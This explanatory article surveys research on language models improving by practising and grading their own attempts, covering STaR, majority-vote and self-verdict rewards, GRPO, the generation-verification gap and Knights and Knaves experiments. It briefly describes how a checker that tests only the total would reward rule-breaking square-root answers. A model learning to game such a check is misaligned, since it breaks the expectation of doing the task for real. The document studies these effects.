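# Bootstrappable competence: when an AI model can improve a skill by practising and grading itself

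## What practising and self-grading mean for a language model

A language model has bootstrappable competence in a skill when it can practise the skill, grade its own attempts and improve by training on the results, without people supplying the answers. The improvement has to carry over to later problems, and it does so because training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. When a model only rereads a draft and corrects an error, the draft improves but the weights stay the same.

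"Bootstrappable competence" is a description, not an established term. Researchers use the terms self-improvement, self-evolution, self-play and unsupervised reinforcement learning, often loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found "self-" words used for everything from revising a single output to agents that rewrite their own code. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines the process more precisely, as one in which a model improves without continuing human annotation or correction, in rounds that each build on what the last one produced.

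### The practice loop

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To write, it draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling, and because it involves chance, the same question can get different answers on different tries. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues passages well but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Further training on requests and suitable responses turns it into an instruction-tuned model.

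Instruction tuning matters here because a model that grades its own attempts has to follow a request to grade. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, chose instruction-tuned models for this reason, since the same model had to solve and grade. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tried two wordings of the grading request on a small base model and found that only one worked. Both wordings worked on the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

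The practice loop has four steps: get a task, sample several attempts, grade them, and update the model. An arithmetic puzzle illustrates all four. The task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each exactly once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

**Get a task.** The task is just the four numbers and the rules, without an answer. Such puzzles are easy to produce in bulk. According to *Miscellanea about 24 puzzles* (The Universe of Discourse, 2017), 466 of the 715 possible sets of four digits can make 24. Only seven of those need fractions, and 3, 3, 8, 8 is "probably the single hardest" of the seven.

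**The model samples several attempts**, say eight. The digits can stand in six distinct orders, each of the three gaps between them can hold any of four operations, and brackets can go in five arrangements, so finding a solution means searching among 6 × 64 × 5 = 1,920 expressions. NRICH's *3388*, a page on a school mathematics site, credits a pupil who went through the combinations using a spreadsheet until he found 8 / (3 − 8/3).

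Grading that expression means checking both its value and whether it follows the rules. Checking the value takes three operations. 8/3 is two and two-thirds, 3 minus that is one-third, and 8 divided by one-third is 24. Other pupils sent NRICH answers such as √(8 × 8) × √(3 × 3), which equals 24 but breaks the rules by using square roots. A program that checked only the total would accept this answer, and the model would then learn to break the rules.

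**Update the model.** The simplest method is to discard the failed attempts and fine-tune the model on the rest, which makes such solutions more probable. In reinforcement learning, the grade becomes a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward attempts less likely. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task by taking each attempt's reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is right, with a reward of 1 against 0 for the others, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right attempt then scores about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The loop then repeats with the updated model.

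Pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct, helps to describe a model's ability before and after practice. If a model solves each puzzle one time in eight, its pass@1 is 12.5% and its pass@8, if the attempts are independent, is 1 − (7/8)^8, or about 66%. Practice can narrow the gap between those figures, because the model already produces some correct attempts and training can make them common. Pass@k means much less on multiple-choice questions, as He and colleagues point out. Sixteen blind guesses at a question with five options include the right one 97% of the time.

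### Where the grade comes from

Suppose that four of the eight attempts at the puzzle give 3 × 8 + 3/8, which equals 24⅜. Plus' *3 3 8 8 Puzzle* (2001) uses this near miss as an example of an answer that does not count. Two more attempts use the square-root trick, one gives 8 × 8/3 + 3, which equals 24⅓, and one is right. What the model learns from this batch depends on the source of the grades.

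One source is the model's judgement of its own attempt, made with the same weights but a different instruction. A single verdict is noisy, so Qi and colleagues asked for several on each attempt and kept only the attempts on which a large enough share of the verdicts agreed. A model that can do fractions and remembers the rules would pick out the one correct expression. But whatever led the model to write 3 × 8 + 3/8 may also lead it to approve that expression.

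Agreement across attempts is a different kind of evidence, because it doesn't involve checking whether any single attempt is sound. The majority-vote reward is 1 for an attempt whose final answer matches the most frequent answer among the model's samples, and 0 otherwise. It grew out of *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which proposed sampling many lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer, and reported that agreement correlates with accuracy. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the vote works. A family orders a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses and tips 20%. Two of three sampled solutions reach $108 and the third omits the appetiser and reaches $96, so majority voting selects the two correct solutions. The same rule fails on the 24 puzzle, where it rewards the four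 copies of 3 × 8 + 3/8 but not the correct expression. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, which limits it to tasks such as arithmetic and multiple choice, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes.

Confidence rewards belong in the same category as agreement rewards. They score an attempt by the probabilities the model assigned to tokens as it wrote. This assumes that a model is more confident when it is right.

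An outside check comes from something other than the model, such as a program run, a proof checker, a game result or a physical outcome. For the puzzle, a few lines of code compute the total and confirm the digits and operations, which picks out the one right attempt in the batch whatever the model believes. But an outside check can miss errors it doesn't test for. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), a study of models that practise on code and learn from running it, concludes that outside feedback corrects only what it can contradict and what the filter on training data lets through. For example, a check of the total alone would not reject the square-root answers.

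Chen and colleagues rank these signals from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, running code and tests, learned judges, and a model's own confidence and consistency. Across their survey, stronger signals went with stronger self-improvement, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. Authors use different labels, and He and colleagues count a model's verdict on its own attempt as an "external" reward because checking is often computationally easier than solving. It is still self-grading, because the weights being trained produce the verdict.

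Their own experiment shows why they set the boundary where they do. They trained two base models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, where the task is to write an expression that equals a given target, as in the 24 puzzle. One version of the training used the model's verdicts, another used its confidence, and a third used oracle supervision, in which grades depend on whether the answer is actually correct. The third version was the standard for judging the other two. On 1,000 further puzzles, both models did better after training on verdicts than after training on confidence. Countdown is a favourable case because checking an expression is much easier than finding one.

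### Closed and open loops

A loop is closed when its only outside input is tasks without answers. In the strict form, as Qi and colleagues state it, the procedure starts with a set of unlabelled prompts and one model, and that model must produce every solution, grade and piece of feedback. A loop is open when an environment provides feedback. For example, the 24 puzzle is a closed loop when the model judges solutions by its own verdicts or votes, but an open one when a program checks them.

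The terms here are also unsettled. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when no human reviews the changes, so a system that tests its code automatically could qualify. Yang and colleagues count a process as self-improvement even if it uses outside verifiers, provided it runs by itself. A stricter definition, in which a closed loop receives no new information about which answers are right, is more useful for judging evidence. Any gain in such a loop has to come from better use of what the model already has. In an open loop, feedback from the environment can correct the model's judgement, so a gain may reflect information the model gained during practice.

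### STaR and what followed

The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) was, as far as Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) knew, the first method by which a pre-trained language model repeatedly used its own writing to improve itself. They began with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a few worked examples that spelled out the reasoning. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the known correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the improved model to write the material for the next round. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% when it only saw the worked examples, 60.0% after ordinary training on the answers, and 68.8% after STaR. On grade-school word problems, the corresponding scores were 3.1%, 5.8% and 10.1%.

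STaR stalled once the model stopped solving new problems, because problems it never solved added nothing to the training set. To fix this, the researchers showed the model the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed. With hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% in one round, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose to 72.5%. Accuracy on the word problems barely rose, reaching 10.7%.

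STaR also needed a starting model that performed above chance. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start improving even on arithmetic. Questions that are easy to guess were another problem, since a random guess on a five-option question passes the filter about a fifth of the time, however bad the reasoning. STaR was only partly bootstrapping, because the model wrote its own reasoning but was graded against an answer key.

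Practice without a teacher came to language models from games, where the rules determine who wins. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 only by playing against itself. Zelikman and colleagues took their inspiration from Expert Iteration, a self-play method in which a fast "apprentice" imitates a slower "expert" and then replaces it. They also suggested that majority votes might stand in for the answer key, and within months Huang and colleagues had trained a 540-billion-parameter model in much that way. They sampled 32 solutions per question and fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached the majority answer. Accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, with voting at test time in both cases. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey from the end of 2022, grouped the two methods together as bootstrapping. Self-rewarding language models, which judge their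 own written responses, followed in 2024. In 2025 a system called TTRL used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning, while Absolute Zero and R-Zero also replaced human-written tasks with exercises the model invented. The literature has since grown very fast. Of the papers that Chen and colleagues collected, 74% date from 2026, although their search favoured recent work.

These results leave three questions open. The first is what a model needs before it starts, since GPT-J could bootstrap and GPT-2 could not. The second is what keeps practice from stalling, as STaR did on the problems it never solved, or from collapsing, when the model's own grades keep rising while its true accuracy falls. The third is how far the gains spread, such as whether a model that has practised number puzzles improves at anything else.

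## Telling a good attempt from a bad one

STaR kept only the reasoning that reached the known correct answer, so GPT-J never had to judge its own work. Without an answer key, practice can help only if the model's own grades separate good attempts from bad ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring how well they do this with the generation-verification gap, which is the rise in average quality from using a grader's scores to choose which of a model's attempts to keep. Researchers can measure the gap before any training, which separates the value of the grades from the side effects of training.

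Song and colleagues give three conditions for this kind of practice to work. The attempts at a question must differ in quality, because a model that always writes the same answer has no better attempt to select. The grades must carry information about which attempts are better. And the trained model must match the quality of the attempts that passed the filter. If its average score falls short of theirs by at most ε, it improves by at least the gap minus ε. They note that ε is often small for large language models, so most of the uncertainty lies in the grades.

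### Calculating the gap

A model f writes the attempts and a model g grades them. In self-grading, f and g are the same model. The true score of an attempt y at a question x is u(x, y), which in these experiments is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The grader has no access to u, so it produces its own score, û(x, y). J(f) is the average true score of f's attempts across all questions.

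A weight function w turns each grade into a weight. In the simplest case, called rejection sampling, w is 1 if the grade reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the probability of each attempt by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities for each question add up to 1, gives a filtered version of the model, written f[w(û)]. The gap is the difference in average true score between the two versions:

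gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

A model that already gets 99% of its answers right can gain at most one point, however good the grader, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. The relative gap allows for this by dividing each question's gain by the room left for improvement. If A(x) is the average true score of the attempts at question x before filtering, B(x) the average after filtering, and U_max the highest possible score, then:

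relative gap = the average over all x of (B(x) − A(x)) / (U_max − A(x))

For example, suppose a model gets 40% of its attempts right on every question. As a grader, it approves 80% of its correct attempts and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it approves 32 of the 40 correct ones and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. Filtered accuracy is 32/62, or about 52%. The gap is about 12 points, and the relative gap is 0.116/0.6, or about 0.19.

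In general, if p is the model's accuracy, a the approval rate for correct attempts and b the approval rate for wrong ones, filtered accuracy is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). Subtracting p gives:

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Filtering helps only when a − b is positive, because everything else in this expression is always positive. The difference is zero if the grader approves half of the correct attempts and half of the wrong ones, or 95% of both, so a grader that approves nearly every correct answer can still be useless. If we swap the two rates in the example, 20 correct and 48 wrong attempts pass, and accuracy falls from 40% to 29%.

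The size of the gap also depends on the model's accuracy, even when the grader is equally discerning. With the original approval rates of 80% and 50%, a model that starts at 10% accuracy gains about 5 points, for a relative gap of 0.06. One that starts at 80% gains about 6 points, for a relative gap of 0.32.

### Why the grader has to beat chance

Reinforcement learning applies a grader's preferences repeatedly, whereas filtering applies them once. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked whether grading errors only slow reinforcement learning down or can reverse it. They found that the answer depends on the same difference, a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for an uninformative one and −1 for one that is always wrong.

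Suppose the grader gives a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. A wrong attempt then earns b on average, and a correct one earns a, which equals b + (a − b). When GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, the b common to both cancels out, and only a − b separates correct attempts from wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, makes the same point.

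Rad and colleagues then worked out how q, the share of a model's attempts that are wrong, changes during training:

rate of change of q = −η × (a − b)/σ × q²(1 − q)²

Here η is the learning rate, or the size of each training step, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong attempts gradually disappear when a − b is positive and replace the right ones when it is negative. When it is zero, training favours neither. The researchers checked this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while corrupting its rewards by set amounts. Accuracy on separate problems rose when a − b was positive and fell when it was negative. As in the earlier GRPO example, training changes nothing when every attempt is wrong (q = 1), however good the grader is.

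This theory is too optimistic about self-grading. It predicts that any positive index eventually leads to perfect accuracy and that a noisier grader only slows progress, but it assumes that the grader approves all wrong attempts at the same rate. In practice, a model repeats its mistakes. If it believes that 3 × 8 + 3/8 makes 24, it may approve that expression every time and reject the correct one. Its index on that puzzle is then negative, even if its average over all puzzles is well above zero, and training will make the error more common. Song and colleagues state a condition that avoids this problem, which is that the weights are positively correlated with the true scores on every question. The gap is then certain to be positive. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the approval rates can shift as the model and its grader change, in which case the formula gives only the current direction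 of learning.

### Bigger models and better graders

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They avoided instruction-tuned models for their main experiments because developers may already have used self-improvement to train them. For each question they sampled 128 attempts and one grade per attempt. They graded in several ways. In one, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the words "Correct" and "Incorrect". In others, the model wrote a short justification followed by a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In another, the model compared attempts in pairs in a knockout tournament.

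The researchers concluded that the smallest models cannot improve themselves, and suggested that self-grading needs a minimum of reasoning and instruction-following. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model fits that conclusion. It solved 11% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and its gap was negative or close to zero under every method. But Qwen-2 0.5B, a newer model of the same size, gained 4.6 points when it graded with one word and kept its highest-rated attempts. When the researchers used a fixed cut-off for that grade instead, the gap was +3.8 points at a probability of 0.7 and −6.6 at 0.8. With justified verdicts or scores, the same model gained less than one point. So the small model's grades contained some information, but whether it helped depended on how the researchers extracted it.

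Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, go further and claim that evaluating text is easier than generating it even for models with fewer than a billion parameters. They asked models to write a sentence using given words, then to judge whether the sentence had done so correctly. A 780-million-parameter model wrote acceptable sentences 27% of the time and judged them correctly 42% of the time. The comparison is misleading because judging was a yes-or-no question, so a coin flip would score 50%. Since 73% of the sentences were unacceptable, a grader that always answered "no" would have scored 73%. Only the largest of the three models, with 11 billion parameters, judged more accurately (66%) than a grader could by always giving the same answer (60%). This experiment isn't evidence that small models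 grade usefully, but they may do so on other tasks, since the training method raised accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 31.2% to 37.1%.

Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in a model's original training, at least under some grading methods. When Qwen-2 models scored word problems from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose from 1.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 10.0% at 1.5 billion, 13.7% at 7 billion and 14.3% at 72 billion. The researchers conjecture that the relative gap rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation, a trend the absolute gap does not show.

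This is weaker evidence of better grading than it looks. As the worked example showed, the relative gap rises with accuracy even when the approval rates stay the same, and accuracy on these problems rose from 26% to 82% across the four models. The rise in the gap is also uneven in places. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model had a smaller relative gap than the 4-billion one under the same scoring method, and the researchers found no rise in the instruction-tuned Qwen models they tested.

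Cross-grading, in which one model grades another's attempts, gives cleaner evidence because researchers can change the grader while keeping the attempts fixed. Within both the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, larger graders produced larger gaps from the same attempts. With the grader fixed, the gap shrank as the model writing the attempts grew, because its errors became harder to detect. A small model could sometimes grade a larger one usefully, but not reliably. In self-grading, the two effects oppose each other because a stronger model grades better but makes subtler mistakes.

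A model can also judge its attempts better by combining different ways of grading them. Qwen-2 1.5B gained 5.3 points on the word problems with one-word grades and 2.8 points with scores. Keeping only the attempts that passed both raised the gain to 7.7 points. The two methods made partly different errors, so an attempt that passed both was more likely to be right.

### Is checking easier than doing?

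Self-grading appeals to researchers partly because many problems are easier to check than to solve. Song and colleagues tested two extreme cases. The first was Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, where they expected no advantage because checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. The second was 4-by-4 Sudoku, where finding a solution takes search but checking one only means looking for repeated digits. The table gives the Qwen-2 models' accuracy before filtering and the gap in percentage points.

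| Parameters | Word problems: accuracy | Gap | Trivia: accuracy | Gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | +0.6 | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | +2.8 | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | +2.0 | 29.1% | +0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | +2.1 | 41.5% | +0.3 | 8.8% | +17.0 |

As expected, trivia showed almost no gap at any model size. The researchers reported only one-word grades for this task, the method they found less stable elsewhere. But one-word grades produced a gap of nearly 5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model on word problems, so the method alone doesn't explain the trivia result.

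On Sudoku, the 72-billion-parameter model nearly tripled its accuracy, from 8.8% to about 26%, while the smaller models gained nothing. Size alone didn't guarantee improvement, though. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points, but Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B both did slightly worse after filtering.

In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much work they take, generalised Sudoku is NP-hard. No known method solves every puzzle in time that grows only as a power of the grid's size, whereas checking a completed grid does take only that long. This difference describes how the work grows for the best available algorithm as the grid gets larger. Although it seems to suggest that checking should be easy, it doesn't show whether a particular language model can check a small grid without making a mistake.

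To check a 4-by-4 Sudoku, the model has to confirm that each of the four rows, four columns and four boxes contains the digits 1 to 4, and that the puzzle's original digits are unchanged. If it judged each of these twelve groups correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would judge all twelve correctly only 28% of the time. Song and colleagues suggest that models have seen many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku. They offer this explanation after the fact and didn't test it.

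A gap near zero in the smallest models may reflect a shortage of correct attempts as much as an inability to recognise them. At 0.7% accuracy, 128 attempts contain on average less than one correct grid. Even the grader in the earlier example, which approves 80% of correct attempts and 50% of wrong ones, would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. The 7-billion-parameter model, at 2.1% accuracy, would have gained about 1.2 points with that grader but instead lost a little, which points more clearly to poor checking.

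*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) argues that researchers use "generation-verification gap" for several different things. A computational gap exists when solving a problem takes more work than checking a solution, as in Sudoku. A factual gap is the difference between recalling something and recognising it, and an aesthetic gap is the difference between producing good work and appreciating it. Complexity theory is relevant only to the computational gap.

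They also found that models can learn to recognise a fact before they can recall it. They trained eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. At each stage of training, they asked the models both to supply the fact and to judge whether a version of it was true or false. The gap between recognising and recalling usually closed with more training, although one small model still had it at the end.

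Recent commercial models show a similar pattern with real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. With p = 0.5, a = 0.8 and b = 0.12, the formula gives a filtered accuracy of 87%, compared with 50% without filtering.

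This result probably differs from the trivia result because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves, while Song and colleagues had models grade their own answers. A model has already given its own wrong answer enough probability to write it, so that answer should be harder to reject than an altered score. The trivia experiment is therefore the better guide to what happens when models practise and grade themselves, though its models are much older. Davidson and colleagues also found that a model's grading can be out of date. After further training replaced an invented fact with a new version, models gave the new answer when asked but still approved both versions.

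*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) had already shown how much the choice of wrong answers matters. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, testing how well each produced answers and, separately, how well each picked the right answer from a list. On 10 of them, at least one model did better than people at producing answers but worse at picking them. On one summarisation task, GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. These results show that a model can write well and still judge poorly, especially when the wrong answers are nearly right, as a capable model's own mistakes often are. They don't show that checking is harder for models than doing, because the study measured models against human performance.

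### Newer models gain less from grading themselves

The models in *Mind the Gap* predate the reasoning models that became common in 2025, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of tasks. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of approved attempts that are correct minus the model's original accuracy. This is essentially the generation-verification gap.

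Older models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something from grading their own attempts. The reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, although generally better at solving the problems, gained almost nothing, which appears to conflict with the finding that larger models have larger relative gaps. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving a problem, leaving few errors to find afterwards. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older families.

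Counting phrases shows that a model appears to check its work, but not that the checks are effective. Another of their results points to a different cause. Reasoning training made the Qwen models more likely to approve their own wrong answers. In comparisons between different models, graders also accepted more wrong solutions when the text resembled what they would have written. Both explanations may be true. Under either, a reasoning model would learn little from practice that relies on its own verdicts on its finished work.

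The same training made the Qwen models better at grading models from other families, whose errors they were less likely to share. But a grade from another model is an outside check, so a model practising alone can't benefit from this gain.

Gains were also larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions about science, society or common sense, which agrees with the earlier contrast between Sudoku and trivia.

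In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and recorded how often each grader approved correct answers and rejected wrong ones. As questions became harder, graders approved a smaller share of the correct answers, while the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend. In a practice loop, good attempts are therefore most likely to go unrewarded on the hard questions where the model has most to learn.

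The strength of the model that wrote the answers, by contrast, made little difference to how often graders approved correct answers, but graders were much more likely to approve a strong model's wrong answers than a weak model's. Filtering with GPT-4o as the grader closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to catch.

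How much a model's solving ability helps it grade depends on the difficulty of the question. On questions of medium difficulty, grading ability rose roughly linearly with solving ability. On easy questions extra solving ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only past a certain level. Qi and colleagues report a similar threshold on logic puzzles, where small models often failed to recognise correct solutions.

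### Why repeated rounds stop helping

A better solver makes subtler mistakes, so self-graded practice should become less useful as the model improves. Song and colleagues tested this by running several rounds on Qwen-1.5 models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote solutions to word problems, judged each one correct or incorrect with a short justification, and trained on those it approved. The improved model then wrote and judged the solutions in the next round.

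The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it didn't last noticeably longer in larger models than in smaller ones. When the 7-billion-parameter model graded with one word instead of a justification, the gap nearly vanished after a single round, because this method tended to push the accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. On harder problems from the MATH benchmark, the gap also levelled off, in about four rounds.

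*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) gives a mathematical model of the process in which the difference between solving and checking ability drives improvement, so progress slows as that difference shrinks. A language model can stop improving while it is still somewhat better at checking than at solving.

Some of the early progress didn't come from better reasoning. In the first round, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models improved more than their gaps could explain. Song and colleagues traced the excess to formatting. The untrained models sometimes reached the right answer but didn't write it in the form the benchmark required, and training fixed that. Anyone comparing only accuracy before and after training would have counted this as self-improvement.

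Practice also narrowed the range of answers the models produced. Over the rounds, pass@k rose when k was small, so a model was more likely to solve a problem in a few tries. It fell when k was large, so even with many tries, a model could no longer solve some problems it had occasionally solved at the start. Researchers disagree about how much such a fall reflects a model's underlying ability. Song and colleagues suspect that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

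They tested that explanation by changing the grader. When they graded the 7-billion-parameter model's attempts against the true answers, pass@k no longer fell at large k, because no wrong answer could pass the filter. When they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the grader, pass@k fell again. The larger model was a better judge, but on some questions it repeatedly approved the same wrong answer, and the smaller model learned to give it.

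## How much skill a model needs before self-grading helps

Unlike GPT-2, GPT-J could improve by practising on its own reasoning, and Song and colleagues concluded that the smallest models they tested could not improve themselves. These results suggest a competence threshold, a level of prior skill below which self-graded practice fails to help or does harm. "Skill" here could mean the model's size in parameters or its accuracy on the task before practice begins. It could also mean grading reliably enough to approve correct attempts more often than wrong ones, or having certain problem-solving habits, such as checking results and backing out of a failed approach.

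These qualities usually increase together, so they are hard to separate, but a shortfall in each needs a different remedy. If size is the obstacle, the developer needs a bigger model. A model with low accuracy could start on easier problems, and a poor grader might improve with better grading instructions. A few worked examples might be enough to teach a missing habit.

### Practising on knights and knaves

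Qi and colleagues looked for a threshold in a strictly closed loop, using Knights and Knaves logic puzzles. Each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver works out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "Ann and I are both knights". If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and Ben would be a knight. But then Ben's statement would also be false, and knights don't lie. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave.

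The researchers could set the difficulty by choosing the number of people in each puzzle, since two people allow four combinations of knights and knaves and eight allow 256. An answer counts as correct only if it identifies everyone correctly. Each puzzle has one known solution, so the researchers could compare self-grading with perfect grading.

The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, trained three sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. They had the models practise on puzzles with two or three people, then tested them on puzzles with two to eight. For each practice puzzle, the model wrote eight attempts and gave 16 verdicts on each attempt. With a threshold of 0.6, an attempt counted as good if at least ten verdicts approved it and as bad if at least ten rejected it. The researchers discarded the rest.

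They then paired good attempts with bad ones and trained the model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the good attempt in each pair more likely relative to the bad one. It does this by reducing the following quantity:

loss = −log S(β × [log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an attempt, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it. S is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good attempt and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1. The formula doesn't use the true answer, so if the model has labelled a pair the wrong way round,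 the same training makes the correct attempt less likely.

In a second method, the model also wrote feedback on each attempt and used it to revise its work, for up to four rounds. When a revision turned a rejected attempt into an approved one, the two versions became a training pair. For oracle supervision, the researchers labelled attempts by comparing them with the true solutions. The table gives accuracy on the full test, and the range for the model's own verdicts covers four thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8.

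| Gemma 3 model | Before practice | Own verdicts | Revision after feedback | Oracle supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 5.6–8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 38.4–40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 47.5–51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model's best result, a rise from 7.8% to 8.4%, came at the strictest threshold. Practice made it worse at the other three. The 4-billion-parameter model improved at every threshold, while the 12-billion one improved at three and gained nothing at the strictest, perhaps because few attempts passed. Choosing the best threshold requires the correct answers, which a closed loop doesn't have, so the top of each range somewhat overstates the benefit of practice.

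The best self-graded run achieved 13% of the gain from oracle supervision in the smallest model, 62% in the middle one and 59% in the largest. Revision raised the last two figures to 72% and 87%. The largest model's score of 52.8% is the only result close to oracle supervision, but that model had less to gain. It already solved 78% of the two- and three-person puzzles before practice, and oracle supervision added only six points to its overall score. The comparison also favours revision, because the oracle-supervised model learned from unrevised attempts.

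### Why the smallest model could not start

Blind guessing solves one two-person puzzle in four and one eight-person puzzle in 256. Averaged over the seven puzzle sizes in the test, it scores 7.1%. The smallest Gemma model scored 7.8%, and it was close to guessing at every level of difficulty:

| People in the puzzle | Blind guessing | 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 18.8% | 20.9% |
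| 4–5 | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| 6–8 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

So this model had almost no skill at the task for practice to build on. Many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses reached through unsound reasoning. STaR had the same problem with guessable questions.

Its grades were little better than chance too. Qi and colleagues gave each of the two smaller models 50 correct attempts and 50 wrong ones to judge. The smallest model approved 16 of the correct attempts and 15 of the wrong ones, a difference of only 0.02 in approval rate. The 4-billion-parameter model approved 26 and 21, a difference of 0.10. With so few attempts, the standard error is also about 0.10, so this difference could be luck.

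The researchers put more weight on recall, the share of correct attempts that a grader approves. Recall was 32% for the smallest model and 52% for the middle one. A grader that rejects most correct attempts leaves few good examples to learn from. But the grading instruction was to reject faulty reasoning as well as wrong conclusions, so some of the smallest model's rejections may have been justified.

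If these approval rates hold for the practice puzzles, only about 22% of the attempts the smallest model approved were correct, compared with 67% for the middle one. Most of that difference comes from how often each model solved the puzzles, because neither model's grading raised the share of correct attempts much. The smallest model had both low accuracy and unreliable grading, and the experiment can't show which did more harm.

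Practice also improved the models' grading. After one round, the middle model approved 31 of 50 correct attempts and only 9 of 50 wrong ones, which raised the difference in approval rates from 0.10 to 0.44. The smallest model's difference rose only to 0.14. The models trained only on solutions, but each uses the same weights to solve and grade, and the middle model evidently improved at both. A model that starts slightly above the threshold may therefore move further above it with practice.

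Revision can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When the middle model revised 100 attempts once, it corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong, so the number of correct attempts rose from 59 to 74. Qi and colleagues report that the smallest model made harmful changes nearly as often as helpful ones, especially on harder puzzles. A likely reason is its low recall. It rejected 34 of the 50 correct attempts in the grading test, and in the revision method a model must try to fix every answer it rejects, including correct ones.

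### Repeated rounds and harder puzzles

Repeating the loop on the same puzzles raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. Each round's figure is again the best result from several thresholds. In the third round, three of the four thresholds left the model worse than it was after the second, so the last small gain may come from reporting only the best result. When the researchers used true answers for the second round instead, accuracy reached 53.2%.

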